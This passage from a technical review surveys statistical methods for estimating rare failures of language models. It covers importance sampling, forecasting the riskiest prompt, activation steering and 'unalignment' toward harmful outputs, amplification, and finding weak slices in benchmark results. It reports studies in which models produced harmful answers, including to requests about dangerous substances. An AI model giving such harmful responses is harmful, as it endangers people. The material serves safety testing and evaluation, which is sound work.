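Of the 17 pairs of model and template with failures at the largest vote size, eight showed savings of 2- to 10-fold, five showed more and four showed less. More votes usually increased the saving, because the remaining failures were more concentrated. For Gemini on the harvest template, the saving was negligible with 4 votes, nearly 3-fold with 8 and 156-fold with 16.

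The estimates were precise enough to separate models that would score alike on an ordinary benchmark. On the template about fish, the failure rates with 16 votes were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, and the 99% intervals did not overlap. Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss, yet each model would be expected to fail less than once in 1,000 random problems.

These savings are probably somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and reported the best results, using only settings whose intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repeats. They could check this because they had already run every problem in each template, but a tester who needs the method would not have those results. The savings are also in problems rather than model runs, so a 16-vote test takes 16 runs per problem, and the resulting failure rate applies only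 to a system that votes. The lowest rate they estimated from failures was 0.017%, well above the 0.001% that "five nines" stands for.

### The pocket that the proposal misses

The cross-entropy method updates its proposal using only failures already drawn. Suppose the model that always fails on leap years also always fails on Roman numerals, which make up another 0.01% of questions, so its true failure rate is 0.02%. The tester doesn't know about the Roman numeral failures and uses the same proposal as before, in which half the draws are leap-year questions and half come from the target distribution.

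Each draw now has a 1-in-20,000 chance of being a question about Roman numerals. The chance that 1,000 draws include none is 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In that case the tester reports a failure rate of about 0.01%, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.0094% to 0.0106%. The tester can't detect the error from these results, because the interval reflects only the variation among the failures drawn.

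In most of the remaining cases, the sample contains one question about Roman numerals. It counts as two failures because the proposal makes such questions half as common as they are in use, so the estimate rises to about 0.21%, ten times the true rate. Over many repeats the estimates average to the true rate, but a single run will almost certainly give a figure that is far too low or far too high. A 95% chance of drawing even one such question would require about 60,000 draws, twice as many as with random sampling.

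Learning can make this worse. If a value never appears among the failures, ten rounds of updates reduce its probability to 35% of what it was. A pocket that depends on two such values then has 12% of its original chance of being drawn, not counting draws from the target distribution. The large early batches are therefore the best chance to find a pocket. A tester can also learn several proposals from separate random starts and check whether they converge on the same failures, though all of them could miss a pocket that is rare enough.

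The method uses failures found during the search to update its proposal distribution, so the proposal never changes if the model doesn't fail. Kim and colleagues left out nine pairs of model and template for this reason. With ten batches of 10,000 problems, a model that fails on 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failures.

### Climbing towards a failure in stages

A graded score can guide the search before any failure occurs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses. Suppose 10% of prompts produce more than 500 tokens, 10% of those produce more than 1,500, and 20% of those produce more than 4,000. The chance of a response longer than 4,000 tokens is then

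0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Each of these proportions is large enough to measure with a small sample. To sample beyond a level, the method makes small random changes to the prompts that reached it and keeps a change only if the new prompt also reaches that level. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models this way, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. They built the prompts from random points in another model's representation of words, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparison under fixed conditions and do not estimate how often users would see such responses.

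A wrong answer to a sum has no obvious intermediate levels. The tester could define them by the share of repeated runs that fail, or by the probability that the model gives to the right answer, but neither helps if the model does no worse just outside a pocket of failures than far from it.

Other researchers have used the model's internal activity to estimate these rates. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model would rank a particular token first on random inputs. One method searches for inputs that produce this result and uses importance sampling. The other measures the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens,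 so its estimate is zero, whereas extrapolation tends to overestimate.

Their own method moves up through levels of internal activity. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than extrapolation on small models with one and four layers, and about as well on those with two. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could do better. A tester checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

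### Rare answers to the same prompt

The failures discussed so far come from rare inputs. A model can also respond well to the same prompt thousands of times and then respond badly. Majority voting hides these random failures, but they matter if one bad response could do serious harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. When it sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

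Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces some behaviour its elicitation probability. They used these probabilities to forecast the riskiest prompt among many thousands from tests on a few hundred. For each tested prompt, they turned the elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the share *S* of prompts scoring above ψ follows

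ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. Setting *S* to 1/*n* then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of *n* prompts.

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. If −ln *p* is 20 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 15 for the riskiest in 1,000, the factor is 0.75, and −ln *p* should be about 8.4 for the riskiest in 100,000. The highest elicitation probability would therefore rise from about 2 in a billion among 100 prompts to about 2 in 10,000 among 100,000, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no bad response.

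They tested the forecasts on prompts asking four Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, and the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific piece of text, which can be calculated directly from a model's token probabilities. A smaller test that sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave accurate forecasts.

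The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the ten riskiest tested prompts already show the pattern of the tail. A small group of much riskier prompts breaks the second assumption. If it makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 will usually contain none of them, and the fitted line will not reflect them. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) identifies this as the dangerous case for forecasts. Its experiments include a small group of high-failure tasks that is usually absent from the test set but contributes about three tasks on average at deployment. Training the model further to make its failures easier to forecast substantially improved the forecasts without making the model worse at its main task, but only a developer can use this method, not an outside tester.

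### Steering a model towards bad answers

Forecasts of this kind need the elicitation probability of each prompt, which takes a lot of compute to measure by repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling over responses, drawing them from a version of the model made less safe by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. They found the pattern by comparing average activity on harmful and harmless examples. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

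A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences can accumulate into enormous weights. To limit this, they blended the steered model with the original at each token, or steered only the first part of the response. They chose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording could change a prompt's probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is of little use for predicting the probability for another.

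Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. The training uses a graded signal, so it needs no examples of the event. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million that required certain tokens to appear, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the training. Even so, on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically only within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

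In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare responses without a trained proposal. They repeatedly cut a response at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours the rare property. They later correct for the bias this rule introduces. They used the method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried it on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, and it never produced one.

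### Copying the promising beginnings

Weighted ensembles use only the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of responses at several points while the model writes them. They group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end badly, then copy responses in the small groups and delete some in the large ones. The copies share the weight of the group they came from.

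Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses look promising, meaning they may lead to the rare event. Together they carry 2% of the weight. The method might continue with 50 responses from each group, so each promising one carries 0.04%. If five of those 50 end in the event and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased whatever the grouping, but a poor grouping makes it less precise.

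One test used a prompt for which a small story model writes a toxic continuation about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activity early in the story and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as random sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as random sampling, because the opening words of a story seldom show whether it will turn toxic. With the best grouping, estimates from 14,336 samples averaged 1.3 in 100,000 over 40 repeats, but their standard deviation was 2 in 100,000, so a single run gives a rough estimate at best. Random sampling with the same number of samples would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time.

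Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, estimates from weighted ensembles that used internal activity were within about 2% of the true rate. Estimates from two proposal-based methods, including Angell and colleagues' steering, were about 60% too low, because these methods' proposals had concentrated on the original kind of toxic story and rarely produced stories that counted as toxic only under the lower threshold.

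### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

Developers often have an earlier version of a model that fails more frequently. Pernice and Aranguri blend a safe model with a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and extrapolate the trend to the safe model (*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*). Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) need to check the responses at only one point (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*).

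The method starts with a model before and after safety training. For each possible next token *u*, let *d*(*u*) be its log-probability before training minus its log-probability after. The amplified model adds α*d*(*u*) to the earlier model's log-probabilities and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to 1. An α of −1 gives the safety-trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction. The tester chooses α by measuring how far the responses move from the earlier model's at different values, which doesn't require checking them for failures. The tester then checks 1,024 responses at the chosen value, α*.

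These responses give the failure rate *P** at α*. The token probabilities of the failed responses also show how quickly the logarithm of the rate is changing there, which is the slope *s*. The estimate for any other α is

*P** × e^(*s*(α − α*)).

In one example, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. At an α of 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the failure rate for the safety-trained model would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000.

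Extrapolating this far assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line, which may not hold. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. The method also needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model.

The same 1,024 responses can also supply an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't need the straight line. Reichherzer and colleagues compared this estimate with extrapolation. On the longer pieces of code, where the model could fail in several ways, they checked how many of the failures found by direct sampling also appeared in the amplified sample. Where at least 90% did, importance sampling was usually closer to the true rate. For one task, none did, and importance sampling gave 1.3% of the measured rate (95% interval 0.8% to 2%). This is the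 same problem as in the leap-year example, but in a real model and much more severe. Extrapolation from the same responses gave 1.3 times the measured rate.

A tester cannot know in advance which failures the amplified sample lacks, but a hundredfold gap between the two estimates is a strong warning. This check can still miss errors. On another task, the estimates differed only threefold, but both were far too low, at 12% and 4% of the measured rate.

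## Finding weak groups in test results, and checking that they are real

A finished test can also reveal weaknesses it wasn't designed to find. After marking the answers, a tester may find that the items the model got wrong share a property, such as a long text or a negative number. All the test items with a given property form a slice. Unlike strata, slices can overlap, and the tester compares them only after seeing the results. Comparing them this late requires no further model runs, but makes it easy to mistake chance patterns for real weaknesses.

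### How methods propose slices

The simplest methods use properties recorded for each item. Slice Finder, the system in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), either trains a decision tree on the model's results or searches combinations of properties directly. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 yes/no properties already give 9,920 slices that fix the values of one, two or three of them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made a complete search practical by skipping combinations that cannot matter. Adding a condition can only remove items from a slice, so if a slice has too few items or errors to be interesting, every narrower slice within it also has too few.

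Photographs often come without recorded properties to group them by. *Domino* (2022) represents images and phrases as points in the same space, groups the images with a statistical model that takes the errors into account, and describes each group in words. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups items by concepts that a model has learned to recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing. It can separate groups where the model misidentified a concept from groups where the model identified every concept correctly but the combination was rare. However, it needs complete labels for the concepts, including any that explain the failures.

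### A tree of skills

For language models, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write the categories. GPT-4o mini described the skill that each question requires, and a program grouped similar descriptions into clusters, then repeatedly split those into smaller ones, down to single questions. GPT-4o mini then summarised each cluster in a phrase. In the resulting tree for MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini itself solved 75.1% of problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

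The method reports a cluster as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both in the cluster and in each of its immediate sub-clusters with at least 20 questions. So if a model is weak at algebra only because it is weak at abstract algebra, the method should report abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues generated results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. In one version, the model solved 70% of ordinary MATH problems and 14% of those that involved one of the weaknesses. The table compares three methods, each of which listed ten weaknesses. Precision measures how much of what a method reported was truly weak, recall measures how much of the true weakness it covered, and F1 combines the two.

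| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff: a language model compares 50 failures with 50 successes | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval: a language model writes one flat list of 20 skills | 0.35 | over 0.99 | 0.52 |

The other two methods covered nearly everything because their descriptions were broad. For example, one planted weakness concerned Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, while the others reported trouble with polynomials and their roots in general.

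The comparison may make EvalTree look better than it is, since all ten planted weaknesses were skills that fit in a short phrase. EvalTree prompted GPT-4o mini to describe skills without the specific content of each question. A tree built from these descriptions would probably miss a weakness like the one Kim and colleagues found, where most of a model's failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7.

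In a small training experiment, Zeng and colleagues generated 128 new problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the model on them. Averaged over five training runs, its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with 128 problems aimed at mathematical reasoning in general. This is some evidence that the weaknesses were real, because training aimed at imaginary ones should not help more than general training. Finding 20 weaknesses with TextDiff cost about 20 times as much in language-model computation as with EvalTree, and with QualEval about 8 times as much.

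A model can score low on a slice even if it has the skill being tested. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, GPT-4 ranked below the much weaker Alpaca 13B in a cluster of requests about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model that lost 47% of its score on a reasoning benchmark after further training. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had ignored the token that marks the end of a text. Correcting this raised the score from 25 to 66, above its original level. The tester should therefore read the failed answers before deciding what a slice measures.

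### Why the worst slice misleads

Suppose a tester checks 41 properties, none of which is related to the model's errors. At the 5% level, each has a 1-in-20 chance of looking significant. If the properties are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%, and the tester will get about two false findings on average. EvalTree runs many such tests without correcting for their number, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to choose a stricter threshold.

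The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of *L* properties, the tester calculates a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the property were unrelated to the errors. The tester then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *r* at which the p-value is no more than

*qr*/*L*,

and keeps the first *r* properties. Under suitable conditions, the share of false findings then averages at most *q*. With 41 properties and *q* = 10%, a single finding needs a p-value below about 0.24%, but if ten properties pass together, the limit for the tenth is 2.4%.

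### Decoys and held-out questions

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tried a different approach, called JANUS, in *Measurement Under Selection*. The tester fixes a list of yes/no properties before looking at the errors and splits the questions in half. In the first half, the tester measures the gap in error rate between questions with and without each property. To see how large a gap can arise by chance, the tester also creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions.

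If *R* of the *L* real properties and *D* of the *K* decoys have a gap of at least τ, the estimated share of false findings is

(*L*/*K*) × *D*/*R*.

For example, suppose that 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. Chance alone would then produce about 10 × 8/200 = 0.4 findings, or 7% of the six. JANUS uses the lowest τ that keeps this estimated share at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on the second half of the questions and confirms those that still have a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction.

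Repantis and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew what to expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions by looking up a renewal code in a set of linked tables. For half of the questions, the project led straight to its code. For the other half, the model had to go from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. The error rate was 65% on the questions with the extra steps and 7.5% on the rest. In several errors, the model gave the vendor or the subsidiary instead of the code, as if it had stopped partway.

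JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved long chains, so they are probably one weakness described in five ways. The sixth was a lower error rate when the necessary rows came near the ends of the tables. Even the real effect of long chains looked larger in the first half of the questions (a gap of 67 points) than in the second (48 points).

The researchers then sampled 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2, two public benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 failed 44% of the MuSiQue questions and 51% of the LongBench v2 questions. JANUS tested properties such as question length, 7 on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none. SliceLine still found slices that looked alarming, including one in LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate.

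A separate analysis of LongBench v2 showed that such patterns can fade. In the first half of the questions, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points, but only one exceeded the threshold set by the decoys. That property was mentioning many names and other entities, and questions that had it showed an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. In the second half, that gap shrank to 5 points.

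The decoys did no better than standard tests. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, followed by the same second check, confirmed the same six patterns and none on the public benchmarks. It also raised fewer false alarms. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench v2 errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern 8.5% of the time and Benjamini–Hochberg 1.4%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate by more than half, but it was still higher than Benjamini–Hochberg's. The second check is more useful than the decoys, since without it Benjamini–Hochberg would have raised a false alarm 4.6% of the time.

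### What a small test cannot settle

The lack of confirmed patterns on the public benchmarks is only weak evidence that none exist. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of the same sizes, each with one real pattern. Half the questions had a property that raised their error rate from 40% by a fixed amount. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the pattern.

| Simulated test | Questions in each half | Properties | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
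|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 80 and 80 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75 and 75 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 55 and 60 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A tester with 150 questions therefore should not trust a moderate pattern found by searching, or conclude that the model has no moderate weakness just because a search found none.

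Repantis and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the number of questions that the second check needs:

*n* ≈ *z*²/(δ − *c*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/π + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − π)].

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the error rates with and without the property, δ is the gap between them, *c* is the smallest gap that counts as confirmed, and π is the share of questions with the property. For an 80% chance of passing, *z* is 0.84. With error rates of 55% and 40% and a minimum gap of 10 percentage points, the check needs about 280 questions if half of them have the property, and about 780 if a tenth do. The first stage needs additional questions of its own.

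Small groups of questions that the model fails far more often than usual are much easier to confirm, provided the tester can write new questions instead of splitting old ones. Suppose a model fails 1% of ordinary questions, but the tester suspects it fails half of those in one small group. Ten new questions from that group are enough to check. If the suspicion is right, there is a 99% chance that the model will fail at least two of them. If the group is no worse than the rest, that chance is only 0.4%.

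*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* used newly generated questions to confirm two patterns in models from 2024. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The other pattern appeared in a problem about a school trip, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 students on six-seat buses need 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer, and much less often when the answer had many divisors. Few testers would have listed prime answers in advance as a property to test. The researchers noticed the first example of this mistake by reading the model's reasoning.

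### Wrong answer keys

Statistical checks do not protect against wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong keys to mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older datasets, and ambiguous questions. If a rule mislabels every question of some type, a model that answers them correctly will appear to be weak on that type, and the same false weakness will appear in held-out questions from the same source.

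This problem gets worse as models improve. If 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and a model answers 99% of the questions correctly, the benchmark will mark it wrong on about 3% of them, and two-thirds of those errors will come from the wrong keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that bad keys and bad questions caused 48% of the models' errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, a similar set of word problems. The program-generated logic puzzles it examined had few or no flaws.

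Selecting the questions that models fail biases scores against the models used for the selection, and it also makes wrong answer keys even more common. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on wrong keys using 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled twice. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. These figures imply that all 66 were roughly 12 times as likely to get an image wrong if it was mislabelled. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the hard questions a tester would hope to find.

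The same thing happens with much harder questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions from six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, the physicists attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent form √6*P*/18. After the physicists corrected or removed flawed questions and regraded the answers, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

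The two scores cover different sets of questions, since the experts removed 86 of the 202. On four of the six benchmarks, they examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. An audit like this finds flaws that lowered the model's score, but misses questions where the model got credit for a wrong answer because the answer key was wrong too. A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the answers marked right.

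Ansari and colleagues then looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still mostly failed after the corrections. Some of its errors followed a pattern. In one problem, all four attempts found the three correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. In others, the model missed a special case that the question allowed, or applied a valid result where its conditions did not hold. These kinds of error would be good subjects for new questions.

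To find bad answer keys without checking the whole test, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* had people inspect every question where at least one of several strong models gave an answer that didn't match the key. This misses any question where all the models gave the same wrong answer as the key. For tests of AI agents, the record of what an agent did can also reveal flaws in the tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), automated audits that used these records flagged 8.5% more tasks with a major flaw than audits of the tasks alone.

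### Random failures, and what to rerun

A slice may also look weak because the model happened to fail a few of its questions in a single run. The tester can rerun the failed questions, but should leave the first run out of the new estimate. If the tester counts only the run that drew attention to a question, the model will appear to fail that question every time, even if it fails only one run in five.

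Rerunning a test does not add questions to a slice. If a slice has four questions and the model always fails two of them, running each of the four 25 times will produce 50 failures in 100 answers. This shows that two particular questions are hard for the model, but four questions are too few to establish a 50% failure rate on questions of that kind.

Questions that passed may need reruns too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, published in September 2026, offers a way to choose which ones to rerun. In the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B described earlier, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe response in five runs. In the separate set of 150 runs, 790 of these prompts (16%) produced at least one.

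The researchers trained a program on the five-run results to predict which prompts would fail. It used each prompt's meaning and simple text features, such as length and readability, and they tested it only on prompts with intents that were not in its training data. Of the tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest, 41% failed in the longer test. Rerunning only that tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for a random tenth.

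A much simpler rule did nearly as well for Qwen. It ranks prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and checking the top tenth would have found about 24% of the hidden failures. A tester can therefore start by rerunning the prompts most similar to known failures. But at least three-quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the riskiest tenth, so a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The method also hasn't been tried on ordinary wrong answers or on prompts from real users.

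Rerunning a prompt many times also gives an automated judge many chances to make a mistake. In a sample of 200 responses, a person agreed with 81% of the failures the study's judge had flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1 good response in 1,000, a prompt that never fails has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 runs. The judge was probably more accurate than that on Gemma's responses, since only 3.8% of Gemma's apparently safe prompts were ever flagged. Even so, a person should read the flagged response before the tester counts the prompt as a hidden failure.
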